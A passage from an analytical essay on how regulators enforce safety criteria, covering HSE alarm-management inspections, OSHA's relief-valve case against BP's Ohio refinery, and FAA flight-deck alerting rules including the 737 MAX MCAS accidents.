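| 30 | Broadly compliant | A number of criteria not fully met, including key ones | Consider requiring improvements |
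| 40 | Poor | At least half the criteria unmet or only partly met | Require improvements; consider an improvement notice |
| 50 | Very poor | Most criteria not fully met | Improvement notice very likely |
| 60 | Unacceptable | No criteria met | Improvement notice; consider a prohibition notice and prosecution if other protections also have serious failings |

A company whose systems are not designed to cope with upsets is unlikely to do better than 30, however good the rest of its work is.

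The COMAH Competent Authority tells inspectors to make the final enforcement decision with HSE's Enforcement Management Model, not from the score alone. The model starts from the risk gap and the authority of the standard. The score mostly reflects how well the company manages human performance, so a company with careless paperwork but a simple, well-protected process could score badly and still have a small risk gap.

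According to HSE, its inspectors have issued formal improvement notices requiring companies to establish a competency framework, which sets out what staff in each role must be able to do. One company was going through a major reorganisation, and another had just had a major incident. These notices show that an open-ended duty can support an order about how a company manages its people, but not how often inspectors issue such orders for bad alarms or whether the orders survive a challenge.

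HSE's offshore inspectors work in much the same way. HSE's *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021) has its own questions and success criteria, and tells inspectors to ask for the alarm philosophy and alarm performance data in advance. It also lists the regulations that the questions support. One regulation requires companies to have appropriate measures for controlling emergencies, and HSE interprets this as covering the design of the equipment people would use in an emergency. Inspectors should consult HSE's human-factors team before taking enforcement action over a problem with control-system design.

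### One plant's alarm log

A hypothetical chemical plant has one operator at its control desk and stores a flammable liquid in a vessel that would cause a major accident if it overflowed. An inspector reads a month of the plant's alarm log, which includes an upset that began when a cooling pump failed.

| Measure | The plant | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes, normal running | 1.5 | No more than 1 (EEMUA 191); 1 to 2 (Emerson) |
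| Alarms in the first ten minutes of the upset | 64 | Fewer than 10 (EEMUA 191) |
| Share of alarms with high priority | 20% | About 5% (Emerson) |
| Safety-critical alarms on the site | 26 | No more than 20 (HSE's toolkit) |

After the first 64 alarms, the next three ten-minute periods brought 22, 8 and 4. By IChemE's definition, a flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes, so this one lasted half an hour. It filled three of the 4,320 ten-minute periods in a 30-day month, or 0.07% of the time, which is well within Emerson's target of less than 1%.

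The plant's monthly figures would therefore look respectable, apart from the alarm priorities. But one of the 64 alarms was the high-level alarm on the storage vessel, and the operator had eight minutes to respond before the vessel would overflow. He noticed the alarm after six minutes, too late to close the valve by hand, which takes four. An automatic trip with its own sensor cut off the flow in time.

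Nixon and Johnson warn against this kind of reassurance because alarm metrics alone may conceal the operator's actual workload. They write that companies need to involve the people who use the system when interpreting the numbers. Their inspections often find operators who misunderstand what an alarm means or are unsure how to respond, problems that a count of alarms per hour would not reveal.

The inspector now applies the seven success criteria for design:

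| Criterion, in short | What the inspector finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Local policies based on good practice | A written alarm policy that follows EEMUA 191 | Met |
| Systems compared with published standards | Done last year, with repairs on schedule | Met |
| Analysis of what operators must do, and in what time | Response timed only in a quiet control room | Partly met |
| Systems that support staff in an upset | 64 alarms, with the vital one noticed late | Not met |
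| Suitable working conditions and staffing | No fault found | Met |
| Performance indicators that lead to improvements | Company tracks only the monthly average | Partly met |
| A framework for human factors in new projects | None | Not met |

Two inspectors who agree on every line of this table can still give different scores. Four of the seven criteria are not fully met, which could be described as "a number" of them (a score of 30), "at least half" (40) or "most" (50). The guide's other descriptions narrow the choice, but they also require judgement. For example, the company has picked an engineer to train in human factors but has not yet found the money. One inspector could see this as expertise "under development", which fits a score of 30, while the other could see it as a plan without resources, which fits 40. Neither would choose 50, because the plant has several examples of good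 practice.

They may also disagree about the risk gap. In its risk assessment, the company assumed that the level control fails once in ten years, that the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and that the automatic trip fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the vessel overflows with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The log shows that during a flood the operator can't respond in time, so his chance of failure is then close to 1. Let f be the share of level-control failures that happen during a flood. His average chance of failure becomes

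f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.1

The first inspector thinks alarm floods are rare and sets f at 10%. The operator then fails 19% of the time, and the vessel overflows about once in 5,300 years. Her colleague sets f at 50% because the same upset can cause both the flood and the loss of level control. With that value, the operator fails 55% of the time and the vessel overflows about once in 1,800 years. The log covers only one upset, so the inspectors can't use it to tell which of them is right.

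One inspector calls the gap moderate and another calls it substantial. Both rely on the published alarm standard, which counts as "established" in HSE's model, so the first starts from a letter and the second from an improvement notice. If the second inspector relied only on HSE's own guidance on operator response, he would start from a letter too, because HSE classes that guidance as an "interpretative" standard even though anyone can read it on HSE's website.

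Consultation between specialists and the option to adjust for the company's record would probably bring the two closer to agreement. HSE wants them to agree, since it lists consistency among the principles its offshore guide should serve.

Both inspectors would agree that the plant has to improve its alarms. Sixty-four alarms in ten minutes and a vital one noticed too late are bad under any text either inspector could use. They disagree about how hard to push the company, which matters because ignoring a notice, unlike ignoring a letter, is a crime in itself.

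### Guidance that hardens into a rule

Companies can object that all this amounts to making law without a vote in Parliament. An association of equipment users chose the figure of ten alarms in ten minutes, and HSE staff put the figure of 20 safety-critical alarms into a toolkit. Yet a company with 26 safety-critical alarms can expect an inspector to ask it to justify them, and a company that falls far enough short of the published standard can expect a notice. In its offshore guide, HSE also expects companies to keep their precautions under review as knowledge advances, including advances in human-factors practice. If the industry's experts tighten a figure, inspectors may therefore expect more of companies even though the law has not changed.

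HSE has some answers. A company may control the risk in another way, provided it can show that the result is as safe. The competent authority published the delivery guide partly so that companies could see how inspectors would judge and rate them. A company that disagrees with a decision can use a challenge procedure. The authority developed this procedure with industry, according to HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*. A company can also appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal, which is independent of HSE.

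These safeguards help most where the company has engineers who can defend an alternative. The objection is right that the guidance binds small firms in practice, because following it will usually be cheaper for them than proving that something else is as good.

It is less convincing as a description of how inspectors treat alarm rates. The delivery guide sets no limit on them, and Nixon and Johnson argue against relying on the numbers alone. In the hypothetical plant, the average of 1.5 alarms per ten minutes exceeds the EEMUA benchmark, but no sensible inspector would start there. The late response to the high-level alarm is much stronger evidence of a problem, and it comes from the plant itself. A binding limit on the average rate would have drawn attention to the less important fault.

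A guidance figure that has become a fixed benchmark also has some of the advantages of an exact rule, because a company can look it up before it designs anything. But it hasn't gone through the open consultation that normally comes before a regulation. The regulator should therefore consult on the guidance its inspectors use most, and state which figures are meant only to prompt questions.

### The persuasive company

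Others worry that open-ended guidance is too soft. The delivery guide calls for "proportionate" arrangements, accepts reliance on operators where the company can justify it, and gives credit for improvement plans with realistic dates. A company with good consultants can supply impressive documents on all of these. The hypothetical plant's managers would stress that the automatic trip worked, that the flood was exceptional and that a new alarm review starts next spring. Each point is reasonable, and together they might persuade the inspector to send a letter instead of issuing a notice.

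The competent authority seems to have foreseen this, because many of its criteria require evidence that is hard to produce in an office. The company must analyse critical tasks on the plant with the people who do them. It should be able to give specific examples of changes that resulted from its own monitoring. To get the best score for design, it must have carried a human-factors plan through a real project. It may hire outside experts, but must keep enough knowledge of its own to judge their work. Offshore, inspectors pick one or two critical tasks and ask staff to walk and talk through each step, which soon shows whether anyone uses the written procedure.

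The control system's log also helps inspectors, because it records the time of every alarm and every acknowledgement. A manager can argue about what "suitably-prioritised" means, but much of the strength of an inspector's argument comes from exact facts like these.

The method depends on inspectors who know what to look for. A general inspector might well accept the monthly averages, and specialists are also needed for much other work. Moon reports in *HF in the Health and Safety Executive* that about 90% of the work of HSE's onshore human-factors team is planned inspection and the rest is incident investigation, so the team mostly meets companies before an accident has happened. That is the best time to prevent one, but companies are hardest to persuade then because they can reply that nothing has happened.

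Outsiders have little chance to notice if an inspector gives in too easily. The delivery guide tells inspectors to give the company its score and record it in their own report, but makes no provision for publishing it. A residents' group near the plant could look up the EEMUA benchmark, but the guide gives the group no way to learn that one inspector had scored the alarms at 30 when another would have scored them at 40.

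## Can a company be cited for ignoring a recommendation? The dispute in American refineries

British inspectors can use a figure from an industry guide to press a company to improve. In 2010, OSHA tried to enforce such a figure as though it were law. It issued citations, which are formal accusations of a violation, against a refinery that BP operated in Ohio. Among other things, OSHA alleged that the pipes leading to eleven relief valves lost more than 3% of their pressure, a limit that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, had recommended. OSHA sought $2.87 million in penalties for all the alleged violations. BP contested them before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent federal body, and in 2018 was left with a penalty of $7,000.

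### A duty without a list

OSHA's 1992 process safety management standard covers American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The threshold for a flammable liquid is 10,000 pounds, roughly 1,300 gallons. The employer must collect written information about its equipment, inspect and repair it, and analyse the hazards at least every five years.

The two clauses that matter most here require the employer to show in writing that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), and to correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits. The employer must make the correction either before using the equipment again or "in a safe and timely manner" while keeping the operation safe.

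OSHA did not define RAGAGEP in the regulation. Its draft had given published codes as examples, but companies objected that they would struggle to obtain all the codes and work out which ones OSHA meant, and that some codes conflicted or were out of date. OSHA replaced the examples with the broader phrase, which commenters had suggested, and explained that it also covered a plant's "appropriate internal standards". The duty is therefore binding but open-ended. The company chooses which practices to follow, whereas in Britain HSE decides what it will accept as relevant good practice.

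### Eleven relief valves

A relief valve is the last protection against a vessel bursting. It opens when the pressure reaches a set level and closes at a lower one. If a valve opens at 100 pounds per square inch and closes at 93, the gap, called the blowdown, is 7%. Once the valve opens, friction in the pipe between the vessel and the valve reduces the pressure at the valve. If the pipe loses 3%, the pressure at the valve is 97 and the valve stays open. If the pipe loses 8%, the pressure there is 92 and the valve closes, although the vessel is still at 100. With no flow there is no friction, so the pressure at the valve returns to 100 and the valve opens again. This cycle, known as chatter, can be fast and violent enough to wreck the valve and release hot hydrocarbons.

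API's recommended practice stated that the loss "should not exceed 3 percent" of the pressure at which the valve opens, but that an engineering analysis of the valve's performance "may permit" a higher loss. API had changed "shall" to "should" and added the option of an analysis in 1994, two years after OSHA required companies to follow good engineering practice.

BP applied the 3% limit to new installations but allowed existing ones up to 7%, or less if the valve had a smaller blowdown. It reasoned that a valve will stay open as long as the loss does not exceed the blowdown, and it counted this reasoning as the analysis that API asked for. Among BP's own specialists, Steve Cloutier wanted 5% and Ed Zamejc defended 7%. The company moved to 5% only after Zamejc retired.

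In 2008 BP hired a consulting firm, Middough, to check all 1,800 relief valves at the refinery for more than $6 million. OSHA inspected the site from 10 September to 18 December 2009 and took its figures for pressure loss entirely from Middough's reports. BP formally adopted its 5% limit six weeks into the inspection. In March 2010, OSHA cited BP over eleven valves with pressure losses of 3.2% to 8.8%. It called the violations "willful", meaning that BP had knowingly disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety, and proposed a penalty of $70,000 for each numbered item in the citation.

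### Why OSHA lost

OSHA argued that 3% was the only good engineering practice for these valves. Its expert witness, Cassandra Hamlin, compared the limit to the law Moses brought down from Mount Sinai. She had managed a study for API in which seven refineries reported 45 releases caused by unstable relief valves. Those releases showed that the danger was real, but they did not establish that 3% was the right limit. A 1998 guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' organisation, called the rule an oversimplification because some layouts do not chatter above 3% and others chatter below it. The guide kept the rule because standards bodies had not yet accepted anything better.

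After a 19-day hearing in 2012, Judge Sharon Calhoun rejected OSHA's argument. She held that because OSHA had written a regulation that let employers choose their method, it could not then make a recommended figure compulsory. For a similar reason, she dismissed a charge that BP lacked a particular manufacturer's form for one vessel. The regulation required information about the vessel but did not mention the form, and a BP engineer had found the information within 30 minutes. She upheld five items concerning undersized valves and excessive pressure on the outlet side of valves, and set penalties totalling $35,000.

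The Commission then reviewed 56 items. OSHA has to prove that a regulation applies, that the company violated its terms, that employees were exposed to the danger, and that the company knew of the problem or could have known with reasonable diligence (OSHRC, 2018). On the pressure losses, the parties disputed only whether BP had violated the regulation's terms.

Two of the three commissioners decided this more narrowly than the judge had. They started from API's recommended practice, because BP had relied on it, and found that it allowed an analysis instead of the 3% limit. OSHA argued that no refinery could have used this alternative, since API had never explained how to do the analysis. The majority answered that API's text did not require any particular method, and that API would hardly have adopted the option in 1994 and reaffirmed it in 2003 and 2011 if nobody could use it. Since the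 3% limit was not the only good practice, the majority cancelled every item about pressure loss.

OSHA had accused BP only of exceeding 3%, and the majority refused to test the valves against a limit that BP had not been accused of exceeding. The majority did not rule that BP's 7% was acceptable. It acknowledged evidence, some of it from BP's own expert Georges Melhem, that the loss should stay some way below the blowdown and that 5% would leave enough room.

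Commissioner Cynthia Attwood dissented on these items. She read the charge as alleging a failure to follow good engineering practice, and pointed out that both sides had argued at length about 5% and 7%. She thought a limit with no margin was not good practice, because calculations are imprecise and valves stick. She would have upheld ten items covering five valves with losses above 5%. BP had assessed the risk of leaving those valves alone until the next planned shutdown, but had done nothing to reduce it in the meantime.

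Attwood also rejected the judge's reasoning, and on this point she has the better argument. A regulation can let companies choose among good practices even if only one practice is good enough for a particular valve. OSHA can enforce an exact figure under an open-ended duty if it proves that any looser figure would be inadequate.

The Commission's decisions on all 56 items were:

| Subject | Items | Result and reason |
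|---|---|---|
| Pressure loss before relief valves | 20 | Vacated: 3% was not the only good practice |
| Undersized valves and excessive outlet pressure | 5 | Vacated: BP had taken interim measures, so it did not yet have to document compliance |
| Undersized valve on a butane drum | 2 | Vacated: OSHA did not prove that the drum was in use |
| Pressure protection on heat exchangers | 18 | Vacated: OSHA proved neither a failure to document nor a lack of protection |
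| Fire-water pipes connected to other systems | 2 | Upheld: BP had no analysis showing that the connections were safe |
| Buildings that an explosion might damage | 9 | Vacated: BP had acted on the recommendations in its own reports |

OSHA won on the fire-water pipes under a duty just as open-ended as the others. The regulation requires a company to determine and document that equipment built to an outdated practice is safe. BP's expert testified that nobody would design the system that way today, and BP's compliance audit had called for a hazard analysis of the connections, but BP produced none. OSHA did not have to prove that the pipes were dangerous or propose a better design, because BP had never made the required determination.

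Christopher Bacon, one of BP's lawyers, told the trade magazine EHS Today that OSHA cannot second-guess how an employer decides to comply. The Commission's decision did not go that far. It left OSHA free to prove that a company's chosen practice is bad, and the majority hinted that OSHA might have proved this for a limit above 5%.

### Two memos on "should"

In June 2015, while the case was still before the Commission, OSHA told its inspectors how to treat recommendations in general. Thomas Galassi, its director of enforcement programmes, issued the instructions in a memo, *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2015). The memo treated "shall" in a published practice as a minimum requirement and "should" as the approach its authors preferred. Galassi (2016) replaced it with another memo of the same title eleven months later.

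| What the company does | OSHA's instructions, June 2015 | OSHA's instructions, May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from a "shall" or "shall not" | Presume a violation | Presume a violation, but let the company explain why its approach is good practice |
| Follows a "should" | Presume that this is acceptable | The same |
| Departs from a "should" | Look for documents showing that the alternative protects at least as well, or that the recommendation does not apply | Presume nothing; judge whether the alternative is good practice |
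| Does something it "should not" | Presume a violation | Presume nothing; judge whether the approach is good practice |
| Uses its own internal standard | Check that it protects at least as well as published practices | Check that it is good practice, with no ranking of sources |
| Breaks its own stricter standard | Consider a citation under another clause | The same |

Even in 2015, a company without the right documents had not automatically broken the law. Inspectors had to check its hazard analyses and other records to see whether its method was as safe as the recommended one. Under the 2016 memo, a company no longer has to document a departure from a "should", as long as it documents that its equipment complies with good engineering practice overall.

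API worded its pressure limit as "should not exceed". If the 2015 memo had applied to BP's valves, an inspector could have presumed a violation above 3%, and BP would have had to rely on API's exception for an engineering analysis. Under the 2016 memo, the inspector would have had to assess BP's reasoning before alleging a violation. The change therefore affects who has to make the engineering argument first, which matters because an agency with few specialists can't examine every unusual choice at every refinery.

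API, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) and the American Chemistry Council had sued over the 2015 memo in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that OSHA had unlawfully expanded the regulation. Four Republican senators made a similar complaint in September 2015. In their letter, included in the Senate HELP Committee's *Lankford Leads Letter to Question OSHA Use of Guidance Document* (2015), they accused OSHA of making flexible recommendations compulsory without consulting the public. They cited one company's estimate that complying with a single standard would cost $10 million per refinery, and another's estimate of $172 million in initial costs. The senators named neither company and didn't show how the estimates were calculated, so the figures are hard to assess.

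OSHA settled and published the revised memo on 11 May 2016, and the industry groups agreed to drop the case. AFPM (2016) announced that the new text dealt with "all of our primary concerns". Galassi called the revision a clarification with no substantive change in policy, which is hard to accept because it removed the presumption against "should not" practices. In April 2026 the 2016 memo was still on OSHA's website with no notice of withdrawal.

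### What guidance can and cannot do

OSHA may tell the public how it reads a regulation, but it can't create a duty that way. Both memos open with a notice to this effect. To add a duty, OSHA must propose a rule and consider public comments. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may issue or reverse an interpretation without first seeking public comment, but that the interpretation does not have the force of law. Lawyers therefore argue about whether a particular document interprets the law or adds to it.

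OSHA lost in 2016 when it argued that a different memo only interpreted the process-safety standard. The standard exempts retail facilities, which OSHA had long identified by their income from direct sales. The July 2015 memo adopted a narrower definition, which would have brought in about 4,800 more facilities at a cost of more than $100 million. The government's lawyers defended it as an interpretation in a court filing reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA PSM Letter*. According to Arent Fox's *OSHA Warning*, the D.C. Circuit sided with the businesses in *Agricultural Retailers Association v. Department of Labor* and held that OSHA should have consulted the public first.

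Arent Fox, which had represented API in the BP case, warned that courts will treat informal guidance harshly, but that warning may be too broad. The retail memo changed which companies had to obey the standard, while the memo on engineering practices changed how inspectors would judge companies that already had to obey it. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the second change was lawful.

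A penalty also requires fair notice, meaning that the company could have found out beforehand what the law required. In *Diamond Roofing v. OSHRC* (1976), OSHA had cited roofers under a rule on guardrails for open-sided floors, but an appeals court held that employers could not be expected to know that "floor" included a roof. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled the fine because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), when it set aside sanctions against broadcasters.

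Guidance therefore has a legitimate use in enforcement even though it can't create duties. An agency that publishes its reading of an open-ended regulation makes it harder for a company to claim later that it wasn't warned. The agency still has to persuade a court that its reading is right.

Courts used to defer to agencies more. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to OSHA's reasonable reading of an unclear OSHA regulation over the Commission's. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept such deference but limited it to regulations that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried to interpret them, and to considered official positions that draw on the agency's expertise. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes but did not overrule *Kisor*. OSHA may still receive deference on an unclear word in its own regulation,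 but it has much less reason to expect any for a number that appears only in a trade association's recommendation.

### Punishing a company for breaking its own limits

Both memos allow inspectors to cite a company that follows published practices but breaks its own stricter procedures. Those procedures are not law, but the regulation requires a company to carry out its written inspection procedures, correct equipment outside the limits it has recorded, and complete the safety actions it has decided on.

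Suppose two refineries have identical valves that lose 4% of their pressure. One has an internal limit of 3% and the other 5%, and both limits count as good practice. Only the refinery with the 3% limit has a recorded deficiency to correct. Its lawyers might reasonably suggest writing 5% next time and keeping 3% as an informal target. Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks create a similar temptation to write weaker commitments.

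When BP adopted a safer policy by lowering its limit from 7% to 5%, the number of valves in breach doubled from three to six of the eleven, on the figures in the citation. BP made the change while inspectors were on site, although it had started the review nine months before they arrived. One company's decision is weak evidence of how others would behave, but it is a reason to doubt that fear of citations always deters companies from adopting stricter policies. The new limit also had a practical benefit, because BP then assessed the risk of valves with losses between 5% and 7%, which the old policy had not required.

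The charges about buildings show the incentive to write cautiously more clearly. OSHA believed that nine buildings might collapse in an explosion and that BP had known this for 15 years. But it had charged BP with failing to carry out the recommendations in two reports from 1994 and 1995, which asked BP only to make a "measured response" and to "consider" reducing the risk. After dealing with ten higher-risk buildings, BP had put film on windows, secured lights and made other modest changes, and the Commission held that these changes were enough. BP would have been in a much weaker position if the reports had bluntly recommended strengthening the nine buildings.

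The same worry arises over safety audits. Under a 2000 policy, OSHA does not use a company's voluntary audits to look for hazards, and will not cite a company for a problem it found and corrected before an inspection. The Commission decided that Middough's reports were not voluntary, because BP needed them to comply with the regulation. Two commissioners added that using truly voluntary audits as evidence would be troubling, since companies might stop doing them. Attwood disagreed, and noted OSHA's view that a complete ban on such evidence would hamper enforcement.

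Nobody in the case offered evidence that companies had weakened their standards or cancelled audits for fear of OSHA, but the risk is plausible enough for a regulator to guard against it. One way is to punish neglect rather than the mere breach of a stricter limit. The American regulation already partly does this, because it lets a company keep running equipment outside its limits if the company makes the operation safe in the meantime and repairs the fault in good time. OSHA could make this explicit by telling inspectors not to cite a company that finds a 4% loss under a 3% limit, records it and deals with it. It would also need to keep insisting that every internal limit meet good engineering practice, so that companies could not escape citation by writing lax ones.

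### The wording that might have won

OSHA could have charged that BP ran valves with losses above 5%, relying on an analysis that left no safety margin, and did nothing to reduce the danger before repairing them. Attwood would have upheld that charge for five valves, and the majority's remarks suggest that the majority was at least open to persuasion. BP would have answered with more evidence, so OSHA might still have lost.

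The choice of limit would have changed how many valves OSHA could pursue. Middough revised some of its figures after the inspection, which changed the totals again:

| Limit in the charge | Valves above it in the citation | Valves above it after Middough's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (API's recommendation) | 11 | 9 |
| 5% (BP's limit from October 2009) | 6 | 5 |
| 7% (BP's earlier limit) | 3 | 1 |

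The narrower charge would have brought a much smaller penalty. OSHA had proposed $770,000 for the eleven valves. Attwood found the violations serious but not willful, partly because BP itself had commissioned the review of its valves. The maximum penalty for a serious violation was then $7,000, so five valves would have brought at most $35,000 if the Commission had set a separate penalty for each. OSHA would also have had to give up its claim that 3% was the only acceptable limit, a claim it presumably wanted to use at other refineries. A win would have covered only valves with a 7% blowdown, judged by the engineering knowledge of 2009.

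OSHA could have avoided much of this by charging BP with exceeding 3% and, in the alternative, with exceeding 5%. It did not ask to amend the citation even after the judge pointed out that it had never accused BP of breaking the company's own limits.

A binding 3% limit in the regulation would have simplified the case, but it would have been worse policy. OSHA would have needed a full public consultation, and refineries would have had to alter old pipework even where the valve was unlikely to chatter. Melhem and Cloutier both testified that shutting down a unit to correct a loss between 3% and 5% could be more dangerous than leaving it alone, because equipment is under the most strain while it stops and restarts. The evidence in the case fits a more careful rule that limits the loss to 3% in new installations and to the valve's blowdown minus two percentage points in existing ones.

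Even that rule would be exact only if OSHA also specified the method of calculation. Middough first calculated the loss at one of the cited valves as 4.6%. After field checks and changes in API's advice on the calculations, it revised figures for the refinery's valves, and the figure for that valve fell to 1.63%.

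## Binding design criteria: warning systems in airliners

OSHA could challenge BP's relief valves only after they were in service, and it had to prove that they broke the law. For a new airliner, the manufacturer has the burden of proof. It must show that the design meets the airworthiness rules before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it by issuing a type certificate. The FAA can therefore reject a bad warning system before the aircraft carries any passengers.

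### What the alerting rule fixes

One of these rules, 14 CFR 25.1322, governs the alerts that tell pilots something is wrong. Its text, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts alerts into three ranks and fixes how each must reach the crew:

| | Warning | Caution | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew must notice | Immediately | Immediately | In due course |
| The crew must respond | Immediately | Later | Possibly later |
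| Colour | Red | Amber or yellow | Any except red or green |
| Senses | At least two of sight, hearing and touch | The same | No minimum |

A red light with a spoken command to "pull up" would reach two senses, as would a light combined with the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column when the aircraft is close to stalling.

The rule also covers false alarms. If a fault in the alerting function sets off an alert that interferes with flying, the pilots must be able to suppress the part of the alert that gets their attention. The manufacturer must put that control where nobody will operate it by accident or habit, and the flight deck must show clearly that the alert is suppressed.

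Two inspectors would agree on whether a light is red and whether a sound comes with it, but they could disagree about whether a fault needs an immediate response, and so about its rank. The same rule requires alerts to be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible" even when several occur together, which is as open-ended as anything in HSE's advice on alarms.

The precise parts of the rule took a long time to catch up with technology. The previous version took effect in February 1977 and dealt only with coloured lights. The FAA acknowledged that it did not cover sounds or rank simultaneous alerts, so it left out much that it should have covered. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had been using issue papers and special conditions, which made more work for the agency. The new version took effect in January 2011, almost 34 years after the old one.

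### The open-ended companion

Two years later the FAA added a very different rule, which contains no colours or numbers. Section 25.1302, reproduced in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers all the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks associated with it. Controls and information must be clear, the equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to manage their own reasonably foreseeable mistakes.

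The FAA's advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) supplies the detail. For example, it explains that information is "clear and unambiguous" if pilots can read it correctly and understand it in the context of their tasks. It says designers can deal with pilots' errors by helping the crew notice and reverse a mistake, making its effects obvious, putting a guard over a switch, or having the system block the mistake altogether. The circular also warns against adding too many protections, because pilots may find ways around those that become a nuisance.

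The circular binds neither manufacturers nor the FAA. A manufacturer may propose another method, but must persuade the FAA to accept it before getting a certificate. The FAA can ask for more evidence or a design change if it decides that following the circular would not produce a compliant aircraft.

### From a criterion to a finding

To begin certification, the manufacturer lists the systems the crew will use, the tasks that go with them, and the rules that apply to each. It then proposes how it will show compliance. It can point to a similar system that the FAA has already approved, describe the design, submit calculations, or run evaluations or formal tests. The FAA expects more rigorous evidence for features that are new, complex or closely connected to other systems.

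An evaluation earns "certification credit" if the FAA agrees in advance that it can count towards approval. The manufacturer carries out the evaluation and submits the data. Once the FAA accepts that the design has met the agreed criteria, it makes a finding of compliance.

The work needed to show compliance depends heavily on how the criterion is worded. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), manufacturers typically show compliance with the alerting rule by describing each light or its electronic equivalent. They may also check that red looks red and amber looks amber under the expected lighting. Showing that pilots can make sense of several alerts at once takes much more work. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the circular for that rule, recommends evaluating alerts alone and in combination, on a representative flight deck, with pilots of varied backgrounds and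 expertise.

The FAA doesn't do all the checking itself. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that Congress has encouraged the agency to delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturers and their consultants. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit inside the company acts for the FAA. For example, the signed FAA statement of compliance for Boeing's *737NG/737MAX Enhanced Digital Flight Control System Certification Summary* (2019) names Boeing as the applicant and records that Boeing's own unit approved the company's data.

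Delegation is attractive because the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could hardly employ enough people to replace them, but the engineer who approves the data also works for the company that needs the approval. That conflict matters least when the criteria are exact. An engineer under pressure from a manager can't easily call an amber light red, and anyone can check later. It would be easier to give in to that pressure when judging whether a system is "predictable and unambiguous".

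### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. In some conditions, they pushed the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to flip two cutout switches.

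Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, took part in both foreign inquiries and examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces the problem to an early step. A manufacturer has to classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how strong the protections must be. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the class for failures that could increase the crew's workload or reduce their control but would not destroy the aircraft.

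That classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that the pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to counter it, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with an FAA flight-test guide that allowed manufacturers to assume that the pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls.

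Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that triggered the stabilizer movement also set off the captain's stick shaker and made the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagree, with an alert for each disagreement. The test included none of these additional effects. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the classification.

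The crews did not behave as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so without using the cutout switches. The Ethiopian captain partly corrected the first nose-down movement, starting about three seconds after it ended. The crew later used the switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that they turned the system back on about half a minute before the impact.

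An earlier Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They noticed the automatic movements after several had occurred. The captain turned the system off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and then left it off. So the failure was survivable, but even this crew did not respond immediately. The Ethiopian captain made his first correction quickly, which also suggests that a limit in seconds would have tested the wrong thing. Pilots can react fast and still need much longer to work out which of several alarming signs to deal with first.

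The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and what happened to these crews. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Five concerned the assumptions:

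- Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking account of every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Manufacturers of other American-certified airliners should do the same.
- The FAA should alert foreign regulators to the problem.
- It should develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots, with help from industry and human-factors experts.
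- It should then write those tools into its regulations and guidance.

The remaining two called for design standards for systems that help pilots identify the main failure when several alerts appear, and for the FAA to require such systems on airliners.

### Why an old design can keep an old rule

The MAX was legally a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in the 1960s. American law generally requires a changed aircraft to meet current rules, but it allows parts to meet earlier rules if the change doesn't affect them, or if meeting the current rules would be impractical or add little to safety. A manufacturer can therefore sell a new model with parts of its flight deck certified under older rules.

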